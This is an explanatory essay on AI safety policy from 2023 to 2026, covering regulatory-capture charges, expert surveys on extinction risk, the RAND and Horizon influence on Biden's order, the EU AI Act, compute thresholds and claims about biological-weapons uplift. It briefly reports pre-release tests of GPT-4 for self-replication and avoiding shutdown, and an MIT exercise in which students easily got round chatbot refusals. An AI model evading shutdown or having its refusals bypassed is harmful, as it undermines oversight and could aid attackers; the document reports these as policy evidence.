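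Critics called Altman's proposal for licences an attempt at regulatory capture. In *Why AI Panic is Not About Safety*, a Newsweek opinion piece from June 2023, Gallagher argued that licences would favour companies with political connections and objected that Altman's persuasion threshold could cover any chatbot. He left out Altman's example about biological agents. Andrew Ng, who founded Google's deep learning team and later invested in AI start-ups, was blunter that October, saying that some large companies were stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and change. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which gave its models away, so his employer also had a stake in the rules.

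Altman's proposed exemption for smaller and open-source projects partly answers this charge. It would have protected a university group or a hobbyist, but perhaps not Meta. A developer can't recall a model after publishing it, and users can remove its safeguards. A large open model would therefore find it hard to qualify for any licence that requires dependable safeguards, whatever its developer's intentions. Ng and LeCun had good reason to worry about that. It doesn't follow that the licence would have been a bad law, because the public release that makes open models useful to start-ups would also make a dangerous one impossible to withdraw. Congress never created the licence, so it hasn't kept any developer out of the market.

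The remaining argument is that a company deflects blame by asking for regulation. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs a New York group that campaigns against surveillance, told The Atlantic that AI companies were trying not to get "lumped in" with Facebook and Twitter. Mark Zuckerberg had told Congress in 2018 that he would welcome the right regulation, and Sam Bankman-Fried asked Congress for clear rules on cryptocurrency in the year his exchange collapsed. A few days after his testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if the EU's planned AI Act was too strict, but he took it back when people objected.

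That episode fits the charge but doesn't prove it. A person can consistently want licences for powerful future models and dislike a particular European draft. But a company that would rather have rules for products it hasn't built than for those it already sells is doing more or less what Whittaker and Cahn described. Whittaker also dismissed the proposed agency as "warmed-up leftovers" from discussions she had heard in 2015, and Altman had indeed called for one on his blog that year.

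Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that monitors automated decision-making, combined several of these arguments in April 2026. He writes that tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI companies point to enormous harms that haven't happened yet, so that present ones look small and only the makers seem able to control the technology. In his account, politicians in early 2023 were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and the AI Act threatened profits. The call for a moratorium and the extinction statement followed, though none of the executives who signed the call obeyed it. Von der Leyen adopted the extinction statement's language, praised voluntary American rules and later pushed to weaken much of the Act. He doubts that anyone planned this at a secret meeting and thinks executives more likely saw that the story worked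 and kept telling it.

The sequence is suggestive, but Kayser-Bril gets some of the details wrong and leaves others out. A charity organised the moratorium letter, which most of the companies with the most to lose from the AI Act did not back. He credits the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, without mentioning the center that published it or the professors who signed. He also says that official documents of the time, such as American ones from 2016, never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI, but the White House report of October 2016 discussed the fear of superintelligent machines before setting it aside. Seven years later officials took the same fear seriously, a change that lobbying or ChatGPT might explain.

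### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the charge that warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with about 10,800 people. The participants lived in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research programme run by Zurich's universities. Some read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about present harms such as bias, or about benefits. The researchers then asked participants how much various risks worried them. If the charge is right, people who have just read about catastrophe should worry less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than people who haven't.

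The alarming headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not change their concern about present harms. In every group, people worried more about present harms than about extinction. Hoes concluded, in a University of Zurich release, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. She seems unlikely to have wanted this result, since she called the extinction story "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper.

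*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went further and declared the claim of distraction untrue. The experiments don't support a conclusion that strong. Reading a few headlines once is different from living through months of coverage. More importantly, the researchers measured what the public worries about, and people can take on a new worry without giving up an old one. Whittaker and Kayser-Bril were mainly complaining about legislators and regulators, whose time is limited. A committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend the same morning on facial recognition, and no experiment on the public can settle how officials use their time.

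Of the subcommittee's six hearings, one dealt with AI and journalism and another with election deepfakes, and both took place after the extinction statement. So senators did not forget about present problems, but this is only weak evidence about the statement's effect, because nobody can know which hearings they would have held without it.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, tested messages about AI and report that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They write that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the idea to their own lives. Such warnings are therefore probably not the best way for a company to distract the public from job losses. Officials may react differently, and von der Leyen quoted the sentence.

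### Do only companies say this?

Many people outside the companies had already signed the extinction statement, but signatories choose themselves, so the list doesn't show how many of their colleagues aren't worried. Surveys measure this better. AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers about the future since 2016. It began as a project at Yudkowsky's institute and has received money from Open Philanthropy, so it belongs to the community that worries about AI, though most of the people it surveys do not. It invites everyone it can reach who has recently published in leading AI conferences and journals.

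AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announced the fourth round of its survey, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

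The researchers estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Because the question included disempowerment, someone could give a high number while expecting humanity to survive under the control of machines. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the frontier companies, who publish less and less at these venues. Companies were therefore not the only ones talking this way, at least by the end of 2024.

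The low response rate is the obvious weakness. People who worry about AI may be keener to answer a survey about its future. Suppose that the nine in ten who didn't reply were only half as likely as the others to give 10% or more. Then the share among everyone invited would be:

0.10 × 51% + 0.90 × 25.5% ≈ 28%

That assumption is invented and harsh, but even under it more than a quarter of the field would give extinction or something like it a chance of one in ten. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 round may have leaned towards alarm. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defended its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 and blamed misunderstandings for the survey's reputation. Most groups of researchers replied to the 2023 round at similar rates, which eases concern about bias between groups but doesn't rule out that the more worried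 members of each group were the ones who answered.

The other answers give the critics considerable support. When AI Impacts asked about the next thirty years, 83% of respondents said the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. About 70% said the same of dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 46% said it of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry when asked an open question. A person can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about other things. The researchers' priorities look closer to Raji's than to those in the extinction statement, though about half of them wouldn't dismiss the statement.

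They did not agree on a remedy. Asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than now, 34% chose slower and 29% chose the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Opinion may well have changed in the intervening two years, but the surveys used different questions, so the figures don't measure the change.

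### Why a test is worth more than an opinion

AI Impacts itself warned in its paper on the 2023 survey that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", as Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported. In its latest survey, researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they gave the same odds by 2098. The two events are close to identical, but the answers are 56 years apart. If a change of wording can move a date that far, a 10% estimate of the chance of extinction is not precise either. It shows that many researchers take the possibility seriously, but gives little indication of whether 2% or 30% would be nearer the truth.

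*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a similar problem. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10% for 18 of the risks, assuming business as usual. If those 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks aren't independent, since one disaster could count under several of them. The threshold for a catastrophe is also lower than the word suggests, because a loss of more than $100 billion counts even if nobody dies. Still, it seems unlikely that many of the experts had worked out what their answers implied together.

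Forecasters can improve when events prove them wrong, and weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction. Publishing papers on machine learning gives a researcher little practice at making such forecasts, and no special knowledge of how hard it is to grow a virus.

Opinions also spread from person to person. Suppose a legislator thinks a danger has a 20% chance of being real, and that an expert is 1.5 times as likely to worry if the danger is real as if it isn't. Ten worried experts who reached their views independently would raise her estimate to about 94%, because the ratios multiply (1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58). Ten who took their view from the same book would raise it only to 27%, the same as one expert would. Real researchers' views are partly independent, and no survey can measure how much.

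*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives an extreme example of the problem. Researchers put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and the models' answer was 10%. This shouldn't be counted as 241 more votes, and it isn't by the researchers, who think the models were probably echoing their training data. That data includes published polls of experts, which human experts also read.

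A test can produce evidence against a predicted danger. If an experiment finds that a model gives people no extra help with dangerous biology, anyone who predicted a lot of help has to explain the result, and a sceptic can repeat the experiment. The best-known test of this kind in early 2023 did not support immediate alarm. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it let an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, check whether the model could copy itself to other computers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The testers found it ineffective at all of these. Most of the people who signed the letters feared GPT-4's successors, so the result doesn't contradict them, but it does mean that in 2023 they were asking governments to act mainly on their judgement.

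## July 2023 to 2024: the first policies and who shaped them

Governments still took action between July 2023 and May 2024. The White House obtained promises from the leading developers, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, Britain hosted a summit, the European Union passed a law, and sixteen companies made further promises in Seoul. Both the companies and people who feared catastrophe had access to many of the officials behind these measures.

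### Promises about models nobody had released

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test models before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks. They also promised to guard their model weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can run the model. The other commitments covered reports of security flaws from outsiders, watermarks, public reporting, research on bias and privacy, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer.

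The commitments required little of the companies. The full text applied only to models more powerful than any available on the day of the ceremony. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it also left out how a bad test result should affect the decision to release a model, and when a company should publish a model's weights. Meta published the weights of some of its best models and most of the other signatories didn't, so a rule on publishing weights would have split them. Seamans, an economist at New York University, thought the companies were probably already keeping some of the promises.

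The companies had plenty of access to the White House. In May, Biden and Vice President Harris had met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the White House held a second meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request. But the White House fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), also lists a meeting between Harris and consumer, labour and civil rights leaders, and consultations with twenty governments. The fact sheet doesn't record who suggested which commitment.

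Victor Menaldo, a political economist, told NPR (2023) that established firms can "game" such arrangements while newcomers have no say. That is a serious objection to a binding rule, but these promises applied only to the companies that signed them, so they couldn't keep newcomers out of the market. Competitors had more reason to worry about the binding rules that might follow. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, used the occasion to support licences for highly capable models. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, reported fears that the cost of complying with such rules would push smaller firms aside.

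Emily Bender, who had argued that warnings about AI advertise its power, told Tech Brew (2023) that Nvidia and IBM might not have signed the White House's voluntary commitments because they were less inclined to talk about machines taking over, but both companies signed in September. Her other suggestion, that the White House could do little to regulate AI with Congress divided and wanted to appear to be acting, has held up better.

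Nobody in government checked whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched for evidence in what the 16 eventual signatories had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences, so the security scores may reflect secrecy more than neglect. Some signatories also made hardly any models and had few weights to protect.

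### "Frontier AI Regulation"

Two weeks before the ceremony, Anderljung, Barnhart and 22 colleagues (2023) had published a plan for binding rules, *Frontier AI Regulation*. They proposed official safety standards, a duty to register and report the development of frontier models, and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. They thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough.

Eight of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or the research arm of Cohere, a smaller developer, and a ninth had done the work as a contractor for OpenAI. Most of the others came from universities and think tanks, and two came from Akin Gump, a law firm. Three of the six main contributors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. No author listed Anthropic as an affiliation, but its co-founder Jack Clark is thanked in the acknowledgements, as are Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser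 of Open Philanthropy. According to a note in the paper, authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

Company employees were therefore helping to design the rules for their own industry, and the paper itself warned of regulatory capture. The warning is to the group's credit, but it doesn't protect against capture. More unusually, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that models then in use did not yet appear to have abilities that posed severe risks to public safety. They argued for acting anyway, on the grounds that developers can't predict which abilities the next model will have, can't reliably prevent misuse once it is in use, and can't stop its spread once the weights are out. They suggested using a very large amount of training computation as a first test for models that might be dangerous, and admitted that their definition was not yet precise enough for a law.

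### The Horizon fellows

On October 13, 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had funded much of the safety field, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a charity called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had in effect created Horizon in 2022, with nearly $3 million set aside for the first group of fellows. Three senators who led on AI for the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

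Federal law allows non-profits to pay such salaries, and other groups place technology fellows too. But Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on its four-person board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Deborah Raji feared that the fellows would help introduce licences that only a few companies could afford.

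Those named denied most of this. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, said the programme pursued no policy goals, didn't choose fellows for their belief in long-term risks and didn't direct them to particular offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said it had played no active part in selecting or placing fellows. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Moskovitz promised that any return on his Anthropic shares would go to charity. The offices of Blumenthal and Martin Heinrich said the senators made their own decisions, and Todd Young's office said its fellow did little on AI.

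Levine also argued that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and help small rivals, who wouldn't have to follow them. That is true of rules that apply only to frontier models, but requiring a licence for anything an official considers risky could work the way Raji feared. Anthropic wasn't asking for licences at that point, and in June Clark had opposed them because licensing "looks like picking winners".

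Lazzaro (2023), summarising Politico's investigation for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. But Horizon listed many of its fellows' placements on its own website, where Politico found them. The funder's links to Anthropic were less obvious to people who met the fellows in Senate offices. Politico established that the fellows had access to policymakers, but did not identify any clause that a fellow had put into a bill. Blumenthal's licensing plan, the proposal that most alarmed the critics, never became law.

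### The executive order and RAND's part in it

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence (Federal Register, 2023). It required any company training or planning to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) to tell the government, describe how it protected the model's weights, and report the results of its safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too, but the order did not require anyone to get permission to train or release a model.

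Until the government wrote guidance on testing, companies had to report any tests they had done on four subjects: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing events, and self-replication. In July, Anderljung and colleagues had given nearly the same four examples of dangerous abilities: biological or chemical weapons, persuasive disinformation, cyberattacks, and escape from human control. The order's basic mechanism, requiring reports to the government on frontier development, was also one of the three building blocks they had proposed.

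The RAND Corporation's part in shaping the order is better documented. RAND is a think tank that has advised the US government for 75 years. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, where Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, had also worked. In April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to a group of policy organisations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members and asked the organisations to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that the document wasn't final. That spring Open Philanthropy granted RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity, to spend as Matheny saw fit. In September Matheny joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

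The same month, Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), he proposed six measures and suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which he described as several times more than any existing system had used. He also told the senators that existing models could already help people cause pandemics. His written testimony cites no experiment for that claim, but Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

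Politico reported in December that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts for the order, especially for Section 4. The fullest public description of that article by an official is in a hostile letter from Senator Ted Cruz, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) posted on its website. Cruz writes that Matheny acknowledged, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped draft it. He also treats the order as part of a censorship campaign, but a duty to report tests on biological weapons is weak evidence of that.

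RAND's spokesman described its work on Biden's executive order as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes him as saying that RAND exists to do research and share it. An AI researcher whom Politico interviewed thought the work went beyond technical help. According to Liberty Nation, he said RAND had become an "influence operation" because it had been the first to recommend key provisions.

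Cruz claims that the order contains all six of Alstott's recommendations. It touches on most of the subjects but does not give him what he asked for on the most important one. In April Alstott had wanted licences, and in September he asked for an independent assessment of each frontier model before, during and after training, with power to hold back any that failed. Under the president's October order, companies instead reported on their own tests.

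People also moved between these institutions. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Matheny, while at the White House, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from the Georgetown centre that Matheny had founded with Open Philanthropy's money. Buchanan worked on AI policy and helped design limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged President Trump to keep. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. Matheny left the White House in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so his hiring decisions can't have been part of a plan for the 2023 order.

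### Bletchley and the safety institutes

The British government's position on existential risk from AI changed quickly. A government white paper in March 2023 mentioned the risk only briefly, as "high impact, low probability". On May 24, Rishi Sunak met the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Punching Up* (2023). The extinction statement appeared six days later, and in June, on a visit to Washington, Sunak announced a global summit. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers at the time as being in a state of panic. The order of events suggests that the companies and the statement influenced Sunak, but he also wanted Britain to take a leading role, and many people had just tried ChatGPT.

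Before the summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported that Sunak was pressing other governments to say that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". He succeeded at Bletchley Park on November 1, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that referred to a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was not binding, but it put into a diplomatic text a concern that the White House had set aside seven years earlier.

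The two safety institutes mattered more. Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce that the government had set up that spring with £100 million. The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had put money into Anthropic and had written that same spring that companies should slow the race to "God-like AI". The United States announced its own institute during the summit, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Neither institute could force a developer to hand over a model, so both relied on the companies' cooperation from the start.

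The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* objected to the choice of Paul Christiano, who became head of safety at the American institute in 2024 and had estimated a 50% chance of doom once AI reaches human level. Christiano had also worked at OpenAI, helped invent a method that developers use to train chatbots, and founded the group that tested GPT-4 before its release. Few people, if any, had more experience testing such models. In 2023 nearly everyone with that experience had worked for a developer or belonged to the safety community, and many had done both, so governments had to hire from these groups to check the companies' claims.

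### Brussels, where companies wanted less

In Europe, by contrast, the companies lobbied to limit their own duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use, with strict duties in areas such as hiring and policing, and had no special rules for general-purpose models. When lawmakers began to add some, developers objected. In September 2022, two months before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, though it could be used in high-risk ways. Time magazine obtained the paper from the Commission and published it in June 2023. OpenAI replied that officials had asked for its comments. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the duties should fall more on businesses that use a model for something risky than on the company that makes it.

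Two groups that seldom agreed pressed for EU rules to cover general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, which feared catastrophe, had campaigned for this since 2021. In April 2023 more than fifty experts on present harms, including Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of warnings about extinction, signed a paper from the AI Now Institute making the same demand. In June the European Parliament voted to impose duties on the makers of all such models.

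The strongest resistance came that November, when the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding duties with codes of conduct that companies would write for themselves. Germany had a domestic developer, Aleph Alpha, and France had a national interest in Mistral, a Paris start-up only a few months old. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder. Mistral's supporters presented it as Europe's independent alternative to the large American companies. In February 2024, after the negotiations had ended, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment.

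The December 2023 compromise kept binding rules but split them into two tiers. Every maker of a general-purpose model must provide documentation and respect copyright, with lighter terms for many open models. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. Their makers must test them, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, secure the weights and notify the Commission. These duties began in August 2025. Industry won a narrower law than Parliament had voted for but failed to get the binding duties removed. The records show that companies that warned of catastrophic risk worked to lighten this law, the opposite of what Stigler's theory in its simplest form predicts.

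### What the compute lines measured

Both the order and the Act use training computation to pick out the most capable models. It is a crude measure, but a company can estimate it before training starts, whereas it can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The usual estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

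| | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| An example at the EU line | 1 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| An example at the US line | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used to train GPT-4. In June 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such numbers, estimated it at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is twice the EU line and a fifth of the US one. No known model was above the US line when Biden signed the order, so the duty fell on the few companies rich enough to be planning one. The EU line covered GPT-4 and probably Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in the week of the compromise. A model with seven billion parameters, the size of Mistral's first, would have had to train on about 240 trillion tokens to reach the EU line.

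Neither threshold looks like an attempt by incumbents to keep out competitors, because newcomers were exempt, whereas Yandle would expect the exemption to go to existing firms. The order did reach some smaller groups, because it set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and these models are mostly built by research teams and biotechnology firms.

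A fixed threshold covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A rule that at first burdens two large companies can end up burdening the competitors trying to catch up with them, unless officials raise the threshold, which both the order and the Act allowed them to do. The rule can also miss capable models, because better training methods can make a model below the threshold as capable as an earlier one above it.

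The order's threshold for computing clusters provides limited evidence about the extent of RAND's influence. The order covered clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, which could in principle perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. Nvidia's best chip of 2023 could perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision then usual for training, so a cluster needed about 100,000 of them to qualify. Alstott had suggested a threshold of more than 10,000 advanced chips. If RAND's draft contained his number, someone in the government raised it about tenfold.

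### Seoul

On May 21, 2024, the day EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included the large American developers, Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese firm Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The framework would set the level at which the company considered a risk intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below that level. If the company couldn't do so, it would not develop or deploy the model.

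On paper this was much stronger than the White House text, which had no such stopping point. But each company would choose its own thresholds and judge for itself whether it had crossed them, and there was no penalty for breaking the promise. (Some of these frameworks later became a legal duty.)

The idea dates from September 2023, when Anthropic published a safety framework that it called a responsible scaling policy. The testing group that had grown out of Christiano's research centre, now called METR, had helped to develop the concept and promoted it that month. OpenAI published its own framework in December, and Google DeepMind did so a few days before the Seoul summit. Britain, which organised that summit with South Korea, had asked companies for their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. So governments invited other companies to adopt a practice that one developer and its outside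 advisers had designed. This suited the three companies that already had such a document, though writing one costs little compared with training a frontier model.

### How strong is the evidence of influence?

The evidence of influence is strongest for RAND. It had access and money, it wrote drafts by Politico's account, and its spokesman confirmed that it had recommended provisions. But the matching number in Alstott's testimony and the order is weaker evidence than it looks. If RAND was already working with the White House in September 2023, Alstott may have given the senators a figure that officials had already settled on. The same problem applies to the four subjects for testing, because the White House commitments of July had already listed biological, cyber and control risks, and anyone drafting a rule by autumn would have known the list.

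Biden might have issued an order even without RAND. The White House had announced in July that it was preparing one, Altman and Microsoft had publicly asked for something stricter, and the companies had already promised to do the tests that the order made them report. RAND probably had more influence on the thresholds and on what companies had to report than on whether they had to report at all. The EU also chose a compute threshold, and no one has shown that Horizon fellows or RAND took part in the negotiations. That might suggest such rules were coming anyway, but European negotiators agreed on their threshold five weeks after Biden signed the order and could have borrowed the idea.

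Wei and colleagues' definition of capture also requires that industry's influence left the public worse off. That is hard to argue for the order, whose reporting duties fell on a few of the richest companies in the world. Its other sections dealt with civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy, so it covered the present harms that Raji feared officials would neglect. It was also short-lived. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* dates its revocation to January 20, 2025. The lighter duties in Brussels are a better candidate for capture. Companies sought them, lawmakers granted some of them, and if frontier models are as dangerous as their makers say, the public lost some protection.

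The Horizon fellows' influence is the hardest to judge. The Washington Examiner concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them, so Open Philanthropy's money may not have changed anyone's mind. It could still have changed who advised members of Congress. Very few congressional staff understood AI, and without a free fellow who worried about pandemics, a senator might have hired nobody, or someone who worried about biased algorithms instead.

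## 2023 to 2026: testing the claim about biological weapons

Most of these early measures mentioned the risk of AI models helping with biological weapons, although almost nobody had tested how much help a model gives. Researchers have since run several trials to find out.

Dario Amodei made the best-known version of the claim that AI could help people make biological weapons to a Senate subcommittee on July 25, 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he said that Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether models could supply knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. He said that existing models could fill in some of the difficult steps towards a weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". A "straightforward extrapolation" of two to three years, he said, suggested a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them unless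 developers added safeguards, and that many more people could then attempt a large attack.

Amodei's extrapolation was less straightforward than he made it sound, because nobody knew how growth in a model's inputs would affect a beginner's chance of success in a laboratory. He measured a model's power by multiplying the number of chips used in training (growing two to five times a year), their speed (doubling every one to two years) and the efficiency of the algorithms (doubling every year). By that measure, power grows between 6 and 20 times a year, or between about 30 and 8,000 times over the period he had in mind.

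Amodei described his findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing. Secrecy was reasonable, since a full account might have helped an attacker, but it meant the public had to take Anthropic's word for the findings. He wanted a law requiring new models, including Anthropic's, to pass safety tests before release, and accepted that this might slow AI development substantially. Reuters reported the reaction in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023).

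### An hour in a classroom

The main public evidence at the time came from a class at MIT, described in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). Students without scientific training, in three groups of three or four, had an hour to find out whether chatbots would help them cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses and explained in outline how someone might obtain them. The chatbots sometimes refused to answer, but the students usually got round the refusals easily.

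Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic viruses widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified some, but with considerable caveats. Chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process, and the work was "a qualitative classroom exercise". Three of the four viruses were not especially likely to cause a pandemic if released, and the fourth, smallpox, was inaccessible to non-scientists. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had contributed.

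The paper recommended having outsiders test new models larger than GPT-3 and removing the most dangerous biology papers from training data. It also recommended that companies that make custom DNA screen every order, which would be worth doing even if chatbots added nothing to the danger.

It is hard to establish how far officials relied on this sort of material. The White House commitments included biological tests four days before Amodei testified, so his testimony can't be the reason for them. But he told the senators that Anthropic had recently briefed a number of government officials, who found its results "disquieting", and those briefings may have had some influence. Biden's executive order doesn't cite studies, and Jeff Alstott of RAND cited no experiment when he warned senators that existing models could help people cause pandemics.

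In autumn 2023 the blogger 1a3orn checked every citation about biological risk in a policy paper on open-source models and published the results in the essay *Propaganda or Science*. The best evidence was Anthropic's own statements, which rested on data that nobody outside the company could see. The rest, 1a3orn wrote, was essentially one experiment "without a control group". An experiment without a group that uses only web search can show that a chatbot gives dangerous information, but not that it gives more than Google does.

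Several people with a stake in the matter commented on *Propaganda or Science*. One pointed out that the policy paper expressly did not claim that existing models were too risky to release. 1a3orn conceded that the essay should have paid more attention to this, but replied that the paper's factual claims were about models at some indefinite point in the future, while its recommendations were for now or soon. An employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity group whose staff had worked on the MIT exercise, said that people in the field base their views partly on facts they consider too dangerous to publish. A critic replied that an organisation using secret information to argue for laws needs evidence and funding that are beyond reproach.

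In SecureBio's next study, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) argued that developers who release a model's weights should be liable for any very damaging misuse that results. Like the previous study, it included no comparison with web search. The team had considered one and decided against it, though one author acknowledged in the discussion that it would have made the study more rigorous.

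### Comparisons with the internet

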